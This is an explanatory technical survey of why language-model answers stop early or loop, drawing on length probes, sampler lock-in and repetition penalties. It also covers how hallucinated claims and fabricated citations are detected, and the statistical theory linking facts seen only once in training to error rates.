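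For Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the probe's predictions were off by 42 tokens on average and the constant guess by 59. Neither error could have been zero, because sampling produces answers of different lengths to the same prompt. Merzouk and colleagues drew ten answers to each problem and found that a typical answer differed by about 35 tokens from the median of the other nine. The probe was therefore fairly close to the best that any prediction from the prompt could do. Some of its success came from obvious features, though. A simple predictor using only the prompt's length and words was off by about 50 tokens, so it achieved about half of the probe's improvement over the constant guess.

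A second probe made a new estimate of the remaining length at every token of the answer. Comparing it with a plain countdown from the first estimate tested whether the model's state added information during writing. On the same mathematics problems, the probe's error was 37 tokens and the countdown's was 44. The probe's error was lower by more than one token in 13 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, so in most cases the stream gained information about length as the answer developed.

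Probes trained on ordinary questions beat the constant guess in 29 of 44 tests on other datasets, compared with 2 of 28 for probes trained only on counting tasks. The counting probes had apparently learned something specific to counting.

The word "Wait", which often marks a retraction, appeared 55 times in 1,287 answers from a smaller model, Qwen3-4B. The estimate of remaining length rose by an average of 73 tokens at those points, while it fell by 0.7 at comparable points elsewhere. That rise was the largest average jump for any of the 7,938 kinds of token in the answers.

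The experiment can't show that the model had detected that more work remained. Long stretches of text usually follow "Wait" in the training data, so the probe could have given the word itself a large weight. The comparison matched tokens by position and by the probe's error on the whole answer, but not by word. The absolute estimates could also be far off. In one example, the estimate jumped from 71 to 277 tokens when about 800 remained.

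Merzouk and colleagues then tried to change the length of answers by steering, adding a multiple of the probe's weight vector to the residual stream as Llama generated text. At layer 24, the strongest shortening setting they considered usable cut the average answer from 227 to 155 tokens, and the strongest lengthening setting raised it to 283. At layer 16, even mild steering toward longer answers made 67 percent of them reach the 1,024-token limit. They chose the layer and the range of settings after looking at the results, and they didn't measure whether the mathematics was still correct. They also didn't test random directions for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the effect is specific to the probe's direction.

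The experiment shows that the information is available and that pushing along this direction can change length, but not that the model uses the estimate to decide when to stop. The results come from small models, apart from one check at 32 billion parameters, and only from answers that ended naturally. Excluding the rest removed 31 to 37.5 percent of Llama's answers on the longest reasoning tasks, so the probe is untested on runaway answers, where a warning would be most useful.

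The probe could still give a rough idea of why an answer stopped early. A low estimate at the end of the prompt would suggest that the model was heading for a short answer from the start. If the probe estimated 300 more tokens immediately before the end token, the model probably stopped through an accident of sampling. Nobody has yet validated the probe for this use, and its errors of 40 tokens or more are too large to judge whether a single sentence is missing.

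### How repetition loops begin

In a repetition loop, the model writes the same passage again and again and never produces the end token. Reasoning models are especially prone to this. In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) built a test of 700 problems designed to provoke loops, such as long division to hundreds of digits and logical paradoxes. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small open reasoning model, looped on 62 percent of them. Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both with reasoning turned on, looped on about 5 percent. Neither looped on two ordinary sets of hard questions, so these rates are a poor guide to how often models loop in normal use.

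Every kind of model produced loops of digits, but loops of whole statements occurred mostly in reasoning models. Statement loops reached 45 percent in one reasoning model and did not exceed 3 percent in any model without reasoning training.

*Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared how often small models loop with how often the larger models whose answers they learned from do. On competition mathematics with greedy decoding, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30 percent of its answers and its teacher, QwQ-32B, in 4 percent. A student that had learned its teacher's probabilities perfectly would loop no more often than the teacher, so the gap points to errors in what the student learned. Harder problems also produced more loops, 51 percent against 13 percent for the easiest ones.

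They explain the link with a small artificial task, in which a model has to find its way through a maze-like graph. In the training examples, each step moves toward the goal with probability 0.7 and returns to the start with probability 0.3. A good student would always move forward under greedy decoding. At a fork with five paths, however, a student that can't tell which is correct divides the 0.7 among all of them:

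$$\frac{0.7}{5} = 0.14 < 0.3$$

Returning to the start is now the most probable single choice, so the model goes back, reaches the same fork and goes back again. A transformer trained on this task reached the goal in only 5.5 percent of greedy attempts, although picking a path at random would have succeeded in 20 percent. On an easier version with shorter paths, the loops disappeared. In a real answer, the easy step might be restating a known fact and the hard one finding the next step in a proof.

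Pipis and colleagues found a second cause of loops in a version of the task where all five paths were equally good. The model developed slight preferences among the paths and kept them on later visits, so greedy decoding retried paths that had already failed. Something similar happened in a real answer, where a model reached a contradiction, started again and made the same mistake. The researchers later retrained the models in these artificial experiments because of a fault in how padding was handled, but their main conclusions held.

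Duan and colleagues studied the model's internals and reached compatible findings. Statement loops usually followed an impasse, where the model couldn't solve the problem but didn't stop. Words like "But" and "Wait" became more frequent, and the sentences began to repeat the same ideas before they repeated word for word. A detector based on the model's internal state caught between 64 and 76 percent of these loops early, typically well over a thousand tokens before the exact repetition began. It also raised false alarms on 24 to 34 percent of normal answers, which is too many to justify stopping every answer it flags.

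Pipis and colleagues found that larger models in a family looped less, while Duan and colleagues found no significant relationship between size and looping. The effect seems to depend on the family. In *Circular Reasoning*, the looping rate among DeepSeek's models based on Qwen fell from 62 percent at 7 billion parameters to 50 percent at 32 billion, but it stayed at around 30 percent among the Qwen3 models. A larger model is worth trying, but it may not help.

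### Why loops continue

Once a loop has begun, repetition makes further repetition more likely. In the maze task, Pipis and colleagues made one training example in a thousand a pure loop, which was enough to push the probability of returning to the start toward 1 as a loop went on. Ordinary training text also contains repeated passages, so a model can learn that text which has repeated several times usually keeps repeating. Duan and colleagues add that attention concentrates on the most recent tokens, which in a loop are all copies of the same passage. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove that attention keeps the loop going.

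Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, asked instead what it takes to get out. As long as a loop continues, the text is completely predictable, so the probability of its surviving is just the product of the probabilities of each repeated token. If a looping sentence has 20 tokens and each has a probability of 0.99, the chance of ten more copies is

$$0.99^{200} \approx 0.13$$

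This loop would probably end soon, but under top-p sampling with a threshold of 0.9 it would never end, because 0.99 is above the threshold at every step and the sampler discards all the alternatives. Even if the end token had most of the remaining 1 percent, the sampler could not select it. Chen and Wang call this a lock.

In a test of how often locks occur, eleven small open models received up to 200 copies of the same passage. With a top-p threshold of 0.9, between 71 and 100 percent of passages were locked through the last ten repetitions, depending on the model. Without top-p, none were.

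Turning off top-p doesn't prevent every loop. At a temperature of 0.6, Qwen3-4B with its normal settings looped until the length limit in 59 of 360 attempts at structured output, such as tables and lists, and in 53 without top-p. The model can still be so unlikely to choose a token that leads out of the loop that it may not do so within 3,000 tokens. Raising the temperature to 1 as well reduced the number to 24, and for Llama-3.1-8B it removed these loops entirely. But Llama then produced only 47 percent of the items requested, down from 66 percent. Pipis and colleagues also regard raising the temperature as a stopgap. In a version of the maze task where the training examples also explored wrong paths, a temperature of 1 got the model out of most loops, but its answers were still 2.7 times as long as those of a perfect learner.

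Some samplers penalize repetition directly. A popular one, DRY, reduced the number of loops but missed many in structured text, because it ignores matches that cross a line break, colon or quotation mark. It also lowered accuracy by 2.5 to 14.2 percentage points on mathematics, where correct work often repeats an expression. Chen and Wang replaced its main rule with one that counts how often the same continuation has already occurred. Only 1 of 1,800 structured answers then reached the length limit, and accuracy in mathematics returned to normal. A successful penalty shows that the model had another way to continue, but not what started the loop.

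### Testing the explanations

For a model with downloadable weights, a developer can run the prompt and the finished answer through the model in a single pass and read the end token's probability at every position. The developer must apply the original temperature and top-p settings in the same order as the software that generated the answer. Chat models often have separate tokens for the end of a turn and the end of a text, so the developer should include every token that can stop generation.

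Suppose a user asks for ten ways to save water and the answer ends after the sixth. If the end token had a probability of 94 percent there, the next step is to find out what in the prompt or training made it so high. If it had 3 percent, the sampler probably picked it by chance, and about 97 of 100 new continuations from that point should carry on. But if the token that would have started the seventh item had 95 percent and the service used top-p at 0.9, the sampler should have discarded the 3 percent end token. In that case, either the developer has the wrong settings or the serving system is at fault after all.

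| Possible explanation | What to measure | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Unlucky draw | End-token probability where the answer stopped | Low, and most new continuations carry on |
| Habitual length | The same partial answer after prompts that ask for different lengths | The end token stays probable even when the prompt asks for much more |
| Apparent lack of room | The same conversation with a larger stated token budget | The end token's probability falls |
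| Locked loop | The probability of each token in the repeated passage | Every token is at or above the top-p threshold |
| Open but persistent loop | The product of those probabilities up to the output cap | The product is close to 1 although some tokens are below the threshold |
| Learning error at a hard step | A stronger model's continuation from just before the loop | The stronger model makes progress |

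Pipis and colleagues ran the last test on one looping answer. They gave the teacher model the same text up to the start of the loop, and it made substantial progress without getting stuck.

Blocking the end token is another useful test for early stops, but a good continuation is more informative than a bad one. If the model then writes four more good ways to save water, it was clearly capable of a fuller answer. If it writes nonsense, it may have been unable to add anything useful, or forcing it past its usual stopping point may have caused the nonsense, as with the LSTMs.

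Many closed models don't provide the necessary probabilities. A developer can then only repeat the request in batches, changing the requested length or the stated budget between them, and count how many answers in each batch stop early. An uncommon early stop may not appear in a small batch.

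## Detecting a hallucinated claim in a single answer

A complete answer can still contain invented facts. Asking again in a fresh conversation can help check one suspicious detail, but a long answer may contain forty, some of which may be true. The first step is therefore to split the answer into claims small enough to check one at a time.

### Splitting an answer into claims

Suppose a model writes about a bridge: "It opened in 1932 and is the finest in Europe. A 2019 study found that it carried 40,000 vehicles a day in its first year." The prompt used in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) gives a model four steps: select what is verifiable, restore missing context, identify relationships, and write out the separate claims. "Finest in Europe" is dropped because it is an opinion, and the bridge's name replaces "it". That leaves four claims: the opening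 date, the traffic figure, the existence of the study, and the study's support for the figure.

Mistakes in restoring context are the most likely to cause a wrong verdict later. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) gives the example of a claim about John Smith's view of government regulation, taken from a podcast episode on electric vehicles. Without that context, a checker may find that Smith opposes regulation of AI or healthcare and mark the claim false, even though the original sentence was accurate. Because the problem may not be noticeable until after the check, the paper proposes judging a claim's wording by its effect on the verdict.

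### Whether the source exists and whether it supports the claim

*Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* (2026) distinguishes between citations of works that don't exist, citations that mix real and invented details, and citations of real works that don't support the claim.

Web addresses are the easiest to check. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) requested each cited address and looked up the dead ones in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. An archived copy shows that the page once existed. If there is no copy, the address was probably invented, though the archive misses some real pages. Among ten systems from 2025 and earlier, 3 to 13 percent of addresses were dead and had no archived copy.

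The archive check also gives a clue to why the links are dead. None of the dead links from four of OpenAI's search models had an archived copy, which suggests that the models made up those addresses. About 65 percent of the dead links from OpenAI's deep research agent had once worked, so the agent had probably retrieved them from an outdated index. When Rao and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a tool for checking their links, the share of dead links fell below 1 percent.

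A working link is weak evidence for the claim beside it. In *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a test on open biomedical questions, nearly all the citations from most models were real. Of DeepSeek-V4's 3,342 real citations, 41 percent supported the claim, 46 percent partly supported it and 13 percent didn't support it. The models that judged the citations read only titles and abstracts, so the full papers may support more of the claims. A second judge put the share that didn't support the claim at 8 percent.

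Web search is better at preventing references to nonexistent sources than at preventing claims that the cited source doesn't support. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* reports that, on research questions, search cut Claude Opus 4.5's rate of reference errors from 38.6 to 7 percent and its rate of content unsupported by the source from 83.9 to 29.5 percent. Someone who only checks that the links lead to real sources would therefore miss most of the remaining errors. An unsupported claim may still be true, but checking that requires another source.

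Looking up every claim is slow, because one sentence can contain many claims and each may need several searches. The methods below check the model's output or activations for signs of error, so they are best used to choose which claims to look up first. Researchers usually score them by AUC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen false item a higher risk score than a randomly chosen true one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means perfect sorting.

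### Token probabilities

If the model gave "1932" a probability of 20 percent, the date deserves a check. The difficulty is that a low probability can also reflect a choice of wording, and an average over the whole answer hides a single doubtful token. The usual average is perplexity:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i\right)$$

If every token in a 40-token sentence has a probability of 0.95, the sentence's perplexity is 1.05. Lowering the probability of a single date token to 0.2 raises the perplexity only to 1.09.

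The method therefore works much better on short answers, where most of the tokens belong to the fact. In tests described below, perplexity with Llama-3.1-8B reached an AUC of 0.90 on trivia questions and 0.76 on long factual answers. In older experiments on Llama-2-7B, *What are Models Thinking about?* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that the lowest token probability separated true from false answers with 54 percent accuracy on one dataset and 58 percent on another.

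### Asking the model how confident it is

A user can ask the model how confident it is, as a percentage. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol gave an average confidence of about 98 percent but was right about 82 percent of the time. Claude Fable 5 was much better calibrated. The lack of variation in GPT-5.6-sol's confidence is a bigger problem than the gap, because readers can't pick out the wrong answers if almost every answer is marked "98 percent". In the version of the test with buried evidence, only five answers had a stated confidence between 60 and 89 percent, and one of the five was right, so a low number was a useful warning but rarely appeared.

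*ConfidenceBench* (2026) compares models by Brier score, the average squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome, counted as 1 for right and 0 for wrong. Lower is better, and a model that always states 50 percent confidence scores 0.25. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103, while the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, worse than if it had stated 50 percent every time. GPT-5 improved from 0.141 at low reasoning effort to 0.117 at standard, but did slightly worse at high effort, scoring 0.121.

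### Sampling again and comparing meanings

Semantic entropy turns the advice to ask several times into a number. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) introduced it, and Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues developed it in *Nature* in 2024. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, set out the procedure:

1. Sample several answers to the same question, typically ten, at a temperature above zero.
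2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers share a group if each entails the other, which a separate language model judges.
3. Compute the entropy of the groups.

If $n_k$ of the $N$ answers fall into group $k$, then

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k, \qquad p_k = \frac{n_k}{N}$$

Suppose that, when asked ten times for the bridge's opening year, the model answers 1932 five times, 1934 three times and 1929 twice. Then

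$$H = -(0.5\ln 0.5 + 0.3\ln 0.3 + 0.2\ln 0.2) \approx 0.35 + 0.36 + 0.32 = 1.03 \text{ nats}$$

A nat is the unit of entropy when the logarithms are natural. The entropy is 0 if all ten answers have the same meaning and 2.30, the maximum, if all ten have different meanings. *HalluScan* (2026) divides the entropy by this maximum to get a score between 0 and 1, which would be 0.45 here.

Grouping answers by meaning prevents "1932" and "It opened in 1932" from counting as disagreement. But two answers share a group only if each entails the other. "May 1932" entails "1932" but isn't entailed by it, so the more detailed answer goes into a separate group and raises the entropy even though the two answers don't conflict.

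The number applies to the whole question, so every sampled answer gets the same score. To judge one answer, it helps to look also at the share of samples in its group. An answer of 1929 agrees with only two samples in ten, and 1932 with five, but neither share shows which date is right.

This version only counts answers, so it works on closed models. It takes five to ten times as much compute as a single answer. Kossen and colleagues reduced the compute by training a linear probe on the residual stream to predict whether semantic entropy would be high. The probe can be trained without an answer key and, once trained, needs no further samples. It transferred to new tasks better than probes trained directly on correctness, but it didn't perform as well as full sampling.

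### Flagging invented names as the model writes them

A long answer mixes true and false details, so one score for the whole answer is of little use. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to score every token as the model wrote it. They looked for invented entities, such as names, dates and citations, because an entity has a clear beginning and end in the text.

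The researchers had models write long answers to prompts about people, court cases, scientific topics and references. Claude 4 Sonnet then searched the web and labelled each entity as supported, unsupported or lacking enough information. They counted the last two labels as hallucinations, so an obscure but real person could count as invented. Training for the two main models, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B, used about 25,000 answers, including some short trivia answers.

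The simplest probe reads the residual stream $h_i$ at each token, near the end of the model's layers, and computes a probability. An entity's score is the highest among its tokens:

$$p_i = \sigma(w \cdot h_i + b), \qquad \text{score}(s) = \max_{i \in s} p_i$$

The function $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Training gradually shifted weight from individual tokens to this maximum, because a probe trained to flag every token equally would learn from misleading labels. In "born in 2002", for example, only the last digits may be wrong. A stronger version, the LoRA probe, also trains small adjustments to the model's own layers. These adjustments can change what the model writes unless training penalizes such changes.

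| AUC on Llama-3.3-70B | Long factual answers | Long medical answers | Trivia | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Linear probe | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| LoRA probe | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.88 |

The medical and mathematical prompts were not in the training data. These are strong results, but an AUC of 0.90 still leaves many errors. With the threshold set to flag 10 percent of supported entities, the LoRA probe caught 72 percent of the invented ones in long factual answers. If an answer has 40 entities and 4 are invented, the probe will flag about 2.9 invented entities and 3.6 supported ones, so more than half of the flags will be false alarms.

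Errors in the labels make these figures less reliable. When Obeso and colleagues planted 904 errors in rewritten Wikipedia passages, the labelling system found 81 percent of them and wrongly flagged 16 percent of the unchanged entities. The method also isn't designed to detect a false relation between two real things, such as a real judge credited with someone else's ruling.

They also tried stopping an answer and abstaining whenever a probe score crossed a threshold. Accuracy on the remaining questions rose, but reducing hallucinations meaningfully also removed about half of the correct answers, which would be too many for most products.

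### Results from 2026

Ant Group's *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) describes probes for 29 open models, including DeepSeek, Qwen and gpt-oss. Each probe reads three layers and produces a risk score at every token. On Ling-3.0-flash, Ant Group's own model, the average AUC was 0.80 on six sets of existing texts and 0.73 on seven sets of questions that the model answered freely. Because the sets differ, the gap doesn't show how judging the model's own writing affects the score. Results also varied widely between sets, with an AUC of 0.86 on questions about supplied passages and 0.49, no better than chance, on a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

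In a separate comparison, using one layer instead of three lowered the hallucination AUC from 0.80 to 0.78. Some of the useful information therefore seems easier to read before the last layer. The probe added less than 0.5 percent to the time between tokens.

Users of a closed model can't read its activations, but they can have an open model read the finished text and run a probe on the open model's activations. *Grounding Probes* (2026) used this method on answers based on supplied documents and reached an AUC of 0.88 to 0.89. Singh (2026), in *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers*, tested seven reader models, the largest eighteen times the size of the smallest, and their scores were within 2.3 percentage points of one another. A small reader may do well on such tasks because the documents contain the facts it needs.

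*External Observers May See More Clearly* (Gupta and Buscaldi, 2026) reports that an outside reader can locate the first token of a hallucination at least as well as a detector that uses the model's own activations. Finding that exact token is still hard. The most precise detector using a small model's own activations was right in 54 percent of its flags and found only 23 percent of the first tokens.

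### Falsehoods the model repeats

Semantic entropy's main weakness is that it won't catch mistakes a model makes consistently, which Farquhar warned about when the University of Oxford (2024) announced the *Nature* paper. If the bridge opened in 1932 and all ten answers give 1934, the entropy is 0.

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured the effect in four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They called an error self-consistent if 15 new samples all had the same meaning as the original wrong answer. They then tested how well detectors distinguished correct answers from self-consistent errors and from errors that varied between samples.

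| Detector | AUC on errors that vary | AUC on repeated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probe on the same model | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| The same probe plus one on a second model | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

Semantic entropy's AUC drops so sharply partly because Tan and colleagues selected errors where the model's repeated answers agreed. It can even fall below 0.5, because correct answers sometimes vary a little. The drop for the other detectors is more informative, since none of them counts repeated answers.

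Repeated errors also matter more as models improve. In the Qwen and Llama families, errors that varied between samples became much rarer with size, while the number of repeated errors stayed level or rose slightly. Resampling may therefore miss a larger share of a strong model's mistakes.

Checking the answer with a second model is the most practical way to catch an error that the first model repeats. Llama-3.1-70B repeated the same error on only 9.6 percent of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B had repeated one. This result covers one pair of models on short questions, and two models that learned a common misconception from similar text can still agree on it.

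A repeated error doesn't prove that the model lacks the fact. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) and *HACK* (2025) describe cases in which a model was highly certain of a wrong answer although it could give the right one. In such cases, rewording the question may produce the right answer, and the conflict between the two answers is a good reason to look the claim up.

### Cost and access

| Method | Access needed | Added cost |
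|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Probabilities from the provider, or the model's weights | Almost none |
| Stated confidence | Text only | A few tokens or one more request |
| Semantic entropy | Text only, with repeated sampling | Five to ten times the cost of one answer |
| Probe on the model itself | Internal activations, plus labelled answers for training | Under 0.5 percent more time per token in Ant Group's test |
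| Probe on a second model | Text, an open model to run, and labelled answers for training | One reading of the text by the second model |
| Checking the sources | Text and access to the sources | Several searches for many claims |

Someone with one answer from a closed chatbot can check it by opening the cited sources, asking a different model about the remaining important claims, and looking up any on which the two models disagree. Training a probe makes no sense in that case, but a company that runs an open model for thousands of users can use the same probe to check all their answers.

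### Transfer to new subjects and models

Many probes fail outside their training data. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, a detector based on Llama-2-7B's activations was 76 percent accurate on data like its training data and 50 to 52 percent accurate on two other datasets, where guessing would score about 50. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) found that none of the detectors it tested beat chance on unseen datasets. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) trained detectors on six subjects in five small models and tested each on every subject. Its results indicate that hallucinations in different subjects involve different neurons.

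*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) also found that linear probes generally failed on new tasks, although some pairs of tasks overlapped enough for transfer. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), which tested the larger Llama-3.3-70B, found that probes trained on any one of five types of truth did work on the others. They did poorly, however, when the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so that the user expected a false statement.

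The probes from Obeso and colleagues held up well on medicine and mathematics. Their training data covered many subjects and their target was narrow, which may explain the apparent conflict with the failures. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors* itself recommends defining hallucination more narrowly and focusing on specific passages. However, the same kind of automatic labelling produced both the training labels and the medical test labels, so the probes could have learned some of its biases. On long answers, probes trained only on short answers scored about 0.10 lower than probes trained on long ones. On short answers, probes trained on long answers scored less than 0.05 below those trained on short ones.

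Detectors have transferred better between models. When Obeso and colleagues had each of five models read the others' answers, AUC usually fell by only 0.02 to 0.04. All the probes did worse on text from larger models, perhaps because a small reading model lacks the knowledge to recognize an obscure fact as true. A detector in *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026), trained on GPT-4o-mini's mathematics answers, also worked on answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and Qwen2.5-7B, but less well on those from Gemini 2.0 Flash. In all these tests, the detector kept the same reading model and only the text changed. Moving a probe's weights to a different reading model would probably fail, because the two models' activations don't correspond.

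Successful transfer doesn't show that a direction causes hallucinations. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) argues that a direction can detect hallucinations without correcting them, so finding the circuits that determine whether a model answers takes other experiments.

A threshold can also stop working when the share of false answers changes. *Grounding Probes* reports that its F1 score, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of errors found, fell from 0.76 to 0.40 on two models that hallucinated in only about 10 percent of answers. Before relying on a detector, a developer should therefore label a sample of answers from the actual product and set the threshold on those. With 200 correct claims in the sample, a measured false-alarm rate of 10 percent has a margin of error of about four percentage points.

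## Estimating which facts the model could not have learned

When a model makes a false claim, it helps to know whether the model could have learned the truth. Its pretraining text mentioned some facts thousands of times, others once and others never. A statistical argument links those counts to the rate of false statements, and it holds even if every sentence in the training text is true.

### Why accurate text still produces false statements

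*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) gives the example of a sentence about a woman who ate a tuna sandwich at a named restaurant last Tuesday. A model that has read many such sentences learns that "sandwich" or "salad" often follows "tuna", which helps it predict text. If the same model writes new sentences like these, it combines names, dishes and restaurants in realistic proportions, and nearly all the results are false, even though the training text contained no errors to copy. The model has correctly learned how people write about their lunches, but it can't distinguish the true reports it hasn't seen from the far more numerous false ones.

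Kalai and Vempala proved a minimum error rate for text generated without a prompt. In *Nature* in April 2026, Kalai and colleagues extended the result to prompts and to models that can answer "I don't know".

### From writing to classifying

The newer proof starts from a classification test. Half of the test's texts come from the same distribution as the training text, so they are all valid. The other half are plausible errors picked at random. The language model serves as the classifier. If there are $|\mathcal E|$ plausible errors, it accepts every text to which it gives a probability above $1/|\mathcal E|$ and rejects the rest. Theorem 1 relates how often the model writes errors to how often this classifier is wrong:

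$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal V|}{|\mathcal E|} - \delta, \qquad \delta = |\hat p(A) - p(A)|$$

- $\text{err}$ is the probability that a text written by the model is an error.
- $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the share of test texts that the classifier gets wrong ("iiv" stands for "Is it valid?").
- $|\mathcal V|$ is the number of valid texts and $|\mathcal E|$ the number of plausible errors. Their ratio is usually tiny, because there are many more ways to be wrong than right.
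- $A$ is the set of texts that the classifier accepts, $p(A)$ the share of training text in that set, and $\hat p(A)$ the share of the model's own text in it. The gap between the two shares, $\delta$, measures miscalibration.

For a single birthday, ignoring leap years, there are 365 sentences of the form "Kalai was born on" followed by a date. One is valid and 364 are false, so the threshold is 1/364. A model with no information gives each date a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold, so it rejects them all. It is right about the false dates and wrong about the true one, which makes up half of the test, so $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is one half. $A$ is empty, so $\delta$ is zero. The theorem gives a minimum error rate of 1 − 1/364, or 99.7 percent. The model's actual error rate, 364/365, is also 99.7 percent.

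The proof is short. Because each half of the test has equal weight,

$$2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} = \frac{|\mathcal E \cap A|}{|\mathcal E|} + \bigl(1 - p(A)\bigr)$$

The fraction is the share of plausible errors that the classifier accepts. The model gives each accepted error a probability above $1/|\mathcal E|$, so this share can't exceed the probability that the model writes an accepted error. The term $1 - p(A)$ is the share of training text that the classifier rejects, which is at most $\delta$ more than the share of the model's own text that it rejects. The model's rejected text consists of errors and valid texts, and the valid texts have a combined probability of at most $|\mathcal V|/|\mathcal E|$. Adding these bounds gives $2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} \le \text{err} + |\mathcal V|/|\mathcal E| + \delta$, which is the theorem rearranged. With prompts, the formula is the same except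 that the ratio uses the largest number of valid answers to any prompt and the smallest number of errors for any prompt.

The result is useful only if $\delta$ is small, and pretraining tends to make it small. If 70 percent of the training text but 80 percent of the text the model generates falls in $A$, then $\delta$ is 0.10. Kalai and colleagues consider multiplying the model's probability for every text in $A$ by a factor $s$, then rescaling all the probabilities to sum to one. They show that the slope of the training loss with respect to $s$ has magnitude $\delta$ at $s = 1$. In this example, reducing $s$ slightly below 1 would lower the loss, so a model flexible enough to make that adjustment would keep improving until $\delta$ was close to zero.

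### Facts that appear once

When facts follow no pattern, a simple count can replace the classifier's error rate. Kalai and colleagues model such "arbitrary" facts by treating the correct answer to each question as random and independent of the others, so knowing a thousand people's birthdays doesn't help predict another person's.

If the training text never answers a question, nothing the model learned can depend on the correct answer. We can therefore treat the answer as if it were drawn at random after training. Accepting a date and rejecting it then have the same expected loss, so the classifier's expected error on these questions is one half whatever it does. Theorem 1 doubles this to one, so the overall error rate must be at least about the probability that the training text never answered a given question.

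That probability is known as the missing mass. Nobody can count unseen facts directly, but Alan Turing devised an estimate that I. J. Good published in 1953: the share of a sample made up of items that appear exactly once. If fact $i$ has probability $q_i$ and the sample has $N$ items, then

$$\text{expected share seen once} = \sum_i q_i(1-q_i)^{N-1}, \qquad \text{expected missing mass} = \sum_i q_i(1-q_i)^{N}$$

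Corresponding terms in the two sums differ only by a factor of $1 - q_i$, which is nearly one for a rare fact, and the sums differ by at most $1/N$. Intuitively, if many of the latest items in a sample are new facts, the next item is also likely to be new.

Let $\text{sr}$, the singleton rate, be the number of questions that the training text answers exactly once, divided by the number of training examples $N$. With a probability of at least 99 percent,

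$$\text{err} \;\ge\; \text{sr} - \delta - \frac{2}{L} - \frac{6\ln N + 35}{\sqrt N}$$

Here $L$ is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question. The 2 is there because each question has two valid responses, the correct answer and "I don't know". The term with $N$ allows for an unlucky sample.

### Birthdays and capitals

If 20 percent of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, Kalai and colleagues expect a pretrained model to get at least 20 percent of birthday facts wrong. The first percentage, called the singleton rate, is a share of mentions, not of people. If a text mentions Einstein's birthday six times, a film star's twice, and two private people's once each, the singleton rate is two out of ten mentions, or 20 percent, even though half of the four people appear only once.

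With a billion birthday statements and $\delta$ at zero, the two correction terms lower the figure by 0.55 and 0.50 percentage points, to a minimum of 18.9 percent. With only a million statements, the sampling term alone subtracts nearly 12 points and the minimum falls to 7.7 percent, so the rule of thumb works only for large collections.

Kalai and colleagues also describe an ideal learner that memorizes every birthday it has seen, even once, and guesses evenly among the dates for everyone else. It is perfectly calibrated, and in the example with a billion statements its error rate is at most about 20.0 percent. All its errors concern people whose birthdays it never saw, so errors don't have to fall on the people who appear once. The facts seen once only indicate how many birthdays the learner never saw.

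There are about two hundred country capitals, and each appears many times in a web-scale training text, so the singleton rate is practically zero and the argument implies no minimum error. The singleton rate is very high for Kalai and Vempala's lunch reports.

| Kind of fact | How it appears in the training text | Minimum error rate from the argument |
|---|---|---|
| What a stranger had for lunch | Perhaps half of the reports appear once | About half |
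| Private people's birthdays | Many appear once | Close to the share that appear once |
| Titles of published articles | Most appear several times | Little or none |
| Capitals of countries | All appear many times | None |
| Which of two numbers is larger | A rule settles cases the text never mentions | None |

A model can still get the last three wrong, but the cause must be something else. This applies to invented references, which are among the best-known hallucinations. Publishers, authors and indexes repeat an article's title, so Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason why a model must invent one. They suggest limited capacity as a possible cause. More data doesn't necessarily reduce the share of facts seen only once, because in many collections a constant fraction of items appears only once however large the collection grows.

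### Experiments with controlled repetition

Testing the link requires controlling how often each fact appears. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) trained very simple models, which predict each item from the one before it, on 10,000 film facts from a database. As the share of facts seen once (the singleton rate) rose from 0 to 100 percent, the rate of false statements rose roughly in a straight line from about 0 to 50 percent. The models also became less calibrated, which is why a false-statement rate of 50 percent can be compatible with a singleton rate of 100 percent.

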